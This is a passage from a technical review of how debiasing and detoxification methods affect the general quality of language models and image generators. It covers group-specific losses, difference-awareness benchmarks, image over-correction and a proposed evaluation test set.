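BiasEdit also reduced general quality in two other papers. Liu and colleagues found that it significantly lowered the language score of every model they tested. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) found that it often weakened general reasoning, as did a fine-tuning method and a method that trains only a few parameters. Both papers promote a competing method, so the researchers may not have tuned BiasEdit as carefully as their own.

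Stronger editing can reduce bias more but still be a poor choice, because it can weaken the model's other abilities. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) found that editing with a task vector, which adds or subtracts a whole set of weight changes, debiased models better than ordinary fine-tuning or preference training but reduced their general ability. *BiasGym* (2025) reports no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from steering activations, and an average loss of about 3% from switching off attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words.

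The most relevant recent test of adapters is *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). The team trained rank-64 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-27B on 500 debiasing examples and 100 general ones. In one type of example, the model identifies a stereotype, explains why it may be wrong and replaces it with a fairer statement. Training lasted 90 steps of 16 examples each, or about 2.4 passes through the data.

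The adapters did not reduce reasoning accuracy, but on their own they reduced bias only modestly. The larger reductions came from having the model revise its own answers, which changes no weights but requires a second response. BiasEdit and another competing method lowered bias to similar levels but made reasoning much worse. Raj and colleagues suggest that such methods may make models give vague answers or refuse. They tested reasoning only with multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show whether the adapters affected long conversations or complex problems.

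### Losses that fall on particular groups

An average can hide a large drop in quality on text by or about a small group. African American English makes up about 0.07% of the documents in C4. If a model's loss on those documents rose by one point, its average loss over C4 would rise by only 0.0007.

Two studies from 2021 found losses of this kind after detoxification, which is meant to stop models from writing abusive text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2, including fine-tuning on non-toxic text. On harmless tweets, one steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for those in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

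Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between the two dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the other dialect. With the strongest setting of another steering method, it was almost 400 times as high. People also compared the models' completions of 50 prompts in each dialect, and the detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in African American English.

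Xu and colleagues blame the labelled data used for detoxification. Annotators who don't know a dialect may mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments name the minorities they attack. A model trained to avoid the "toxic" examples then also learns to avoid the dialect and mentions of minorities.

Filtering the training data had a similar effect in experiments by Welbl and colleagues. Their unfiltered model predicted text about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering increased the loss more for actresses. It also hurt predictions of African American English more than those of White-Aligned English. Welbl and colleagues think less biased classifiers might avoid this.

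These models are old and small, so the results don't show how large the effect would be today. But the cause remains, since the 2026 tests of text filters described earlier also found large differences between groups. Averages also hid a problem in a recent fine-tuning experiment. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that were fine-tuned to reduce gender bias. Their overall scores improved, but in ambiguous situations they became more biased about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

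Separate loss figures for each group can still miss harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples, it can raise the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$. If the filter accepts a quarter of samples and the text has 100 tokens, the increase is at most 0.014. A filter that rejected every text about women could therefore have almost no effect on the loss, so people also need to read the model's output.

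### When group differences matter

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classed 32 as rewarding models that ignore group differences. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which require a model to distinguish between groups and half to treat them the same.

Some questions are factual. For example, a US shop that bans headwear can legally refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it must generally accommodate a hijab. Others depend on values, such as whether employers should make an extra effort to recruit Black management analysts.

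The benchmark has two scores. Let $A$ be the number of correct answers to the $N$ questions where groups differ, and $F$ the number of times the model makes a distinction where it shouldn't:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+F}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of each kind. It makes the right distinction in 900 of the first kind, but it also makes a distinction in 900 of the second. It would score 0.9 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing would score about a third on both.

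GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B did best on popular fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every test. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in a job denied any difference when told to be fair.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, also tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6. They had each model decide whether group differences mattered before it answered. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, so some of these failures may come from how a model reaches its answer rather than from missing knowledge. But the test used only the value-based questions, where people can reasonably reject the official answer, and a model can raise its difference awareness score just by making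 more distinctions between groups.

Both studies changed prompts rather than weights, so they don't show how fine-tuning or adapters would affect these scores. A developer can test this by running the same questions on a fine-tuned or adapted model.

### Over-correction in image generators

An image generator over-corrects when it varies a person's identity even though the prompt fixes it. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, developed a test for this called DivBench. It has 20 open prompts, such as "farmer", 20 that fix gender, such as "pope", and 20 that fix race, such as "Maasai person". For each prompt, the team generated 100 pictures and compared the groups shown with those that fit:

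$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{predicted labels}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{true labels}}$$

If a generator draws both male and female popes, its recall for gender is 1 but its precision is 0.5. If it draws only male farmers, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. The definitions seem to count which groups appear, not how often, in which case one woman among 100 farmers would give full recall. An audit therefore also needs to measure each group's share.

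Most of the nine generators had high precision but low recall, so too little variety was the more common fault. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall but over-corrected more than the others. The team then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering towards a random gender and race, whatever the prompt, caused over-correction. First using a language model to identify which attributes the prompt left open worked better, and adding its choices to the prompt gave the best scores. The team didn't test fine-tuned generators or adapters.

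The best-known case of over-correction is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced images of racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes. This is generally attributed to instructions that added diversity to users' prompts, not to a change in the image model's weights. A company can withdraw such instructions at once, but to undo a similar mistake in fully fine-tuned or merged weights, it has to restore an earlier version or retrain the model. Even so, Friedrich and colleagues say that Google's attempts to fix the problem led it to block harmless prompts.

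Instructions are also easier to inspect, because a system like Nizam and Davis's can record the chosen target and its sources for each request.

### A minimum test set

A developer should run these tests on both the original and the debiased model:

| What to test | Language model | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Perplexity on text from a new source, knowledge and reasoning questions, and a sample of long answers read by people | FID, CLIPScore and a sample of pictures checked by people |
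| Content without people | Code, arithmetic and science | Landscapes, animals and objects |
| Content about people | Biographies, stories and conversations | Portraits, groups and people at work, including their hands and faces |
| Results by group | Separate scores for each dialect and for text about each group | Separate quality scores for pictures of each group |
| Relevant group information | Family words, laws and history, scored for both difference and contextual awareness | Prompts that state an identity, imply one or describe a historical scene |

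A third model trained for just as long on ordinary data is a useful control, as in the experiment by Görge and colleagues. Each group needs enough test questions of its own. When about 80% of answers are correct, the margin of error for the difference between two models is roughly 3.5 points with 1,000 questions and about 11 points with 100. It is somewhat smaller if both models answer the same questions.

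The developer should decide in advance how much loss is acceptable in each row, because a gain in one can hide a loss in another. The pattern of losses also suggests what to fix:

- **Worse at code or landscapes:** training has probably overwritten other skills. A lower learning rate or a stronger preservation term may help.
- **Worse for one group or dialect:** a filter may have removed too much of that group's material, so the developer should check a sample of the deleted data.
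- **Worse only when identity matters:** the training data need examples that name a group or describe a historical setting, with the correct people in them.
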